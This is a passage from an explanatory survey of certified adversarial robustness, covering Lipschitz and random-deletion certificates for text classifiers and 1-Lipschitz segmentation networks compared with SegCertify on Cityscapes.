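The exhaustive search confirms that the one-edit totals are not too high, although individual certificates could still be false. Nobody ran such a search for two edits, so the two-edit totals are unproved. Testing every possible one-edit change to an AG-News text means checking up to 85,686 variants. By the paper's timings, LipsLev was about 900 to 140,000 times faster than this search, which is less than the speed-up of four to seven orders of magnitude reported in the paper's text.

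Constraining the networks to be 1-Lipschitz greatly reduces their accuracy. On SST-2 validation data, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% clean accuracy with no certified predictions, while the 1-Lipschitz networks reached only 63% to 67%. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character usually matters less in a long text.

Random deletion can also certify robustness to edits. *RS-Del* (2023) classifies many copies of a sequence, deleting each element from each copy with probability q. After r edits, the deletions still remove every trace of them with probability at least q^r. If the top class originally has probability p, it therefore keeps at least p − 1 + q^r. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, this stays above one half for up to five edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies this method to text classification and also uses the runner-up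 class's probability. Random deletion is a form of randomized smoothing and has the same drawbacks.

### Do any of these results cover large language models?

No Lipschitz certificate described here covers a large language model. None of the experiments on language models certified an output. Some measured single layers in BERT and GPT-2, Kim and colleagues used character-level transformers, and Newhouse and colleagues used transformers that are tiny by current standards. LipsLev's certificates are for convolutional classifiers that read one character at a time.

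Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why LipsLev does not extend directly to transformers. Besides the problem with attention, most transformers use a tokeniser, which groups characters before the network processes them. One typo can change how a whole word is split, and nobody has bounded that effect with a Lipschitz constant. Leaving out the tokeniser is not an easy solution, because transformers have performed poorly on some character-level classification tasks. Random deletion could certify a label that a language model assigns to a text, but not a long answer that it writes.

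### Certifying every pixel at once

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) builds a convolutional network for this task from 1-Lipschitz layers. The network leaves out attention because attention is not Lipschitz.

One forward pass gives a margin for every pixel, and dividing each margin by √2·L gives that pixel's certified radius. L bounds the change in all the scores together, and each pixel has its own scores, so if a perturbation of size ε changes the class of several pixels, the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². To bound how many pixels can change, the program sorts the radii from smallest to largest and adds their squares until the total would exceed ε². For example, take four pixels with radii 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.2, and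 an attack of size 0.1. Three of the radii are below 0.1, but their squares add up to 0.011, which is more than 0.01, so at most two pixels can change.

The table compares this method with SegCertify, a form of randomized smoothing, on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from the Cityscapes dataset. The percentages are certified pixel accuracies.

| l2 radius | Lipschitz network, 1 run, 0.1 s (%) | SegCertify, about 1 minute (%) |
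|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.8 | 83.1 (80 runs) |
| 0.17 | 77.3 | 84.8 (120 runs) |

SegCertify was more accurate at both radii but took about 600 times as long, which is too slow for a moving car. Because it was so slow, Massena and colleagues tested it on only 100 images. Some of its advantage came from using an unconstrained network. When they applied it to a Lipschitz network on smaller images of pets, it needed more than 1,000 runs to beat that network's own certificate.

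Certified pixel accuracy can be high even when small objects are poorly protected, because large areas such as roads and buildings dominate the average. For the class "person", Massena and colleagues used intersection over union, which is the number of correctly labelled person pixels divided by the number of pixels that are labelled as a person, show a person, or both. It was 47.4% without an attack, but the certificate guaranteed only 31.8% at radius 0.01 and 3.8% at radius 0.1. A perturbation of size 0.1 spread evenly over the image would change each colour value by only about 0.014 of an 8-bit level. In a network that finds polyps in endoscopy images, the certificate at radius 0.1 did not rule out an attack that hid up to 61% of the polyp pixels. Real attacks may do less damage, because the calculation allows changes to the network's scores that no change to the image can produce.
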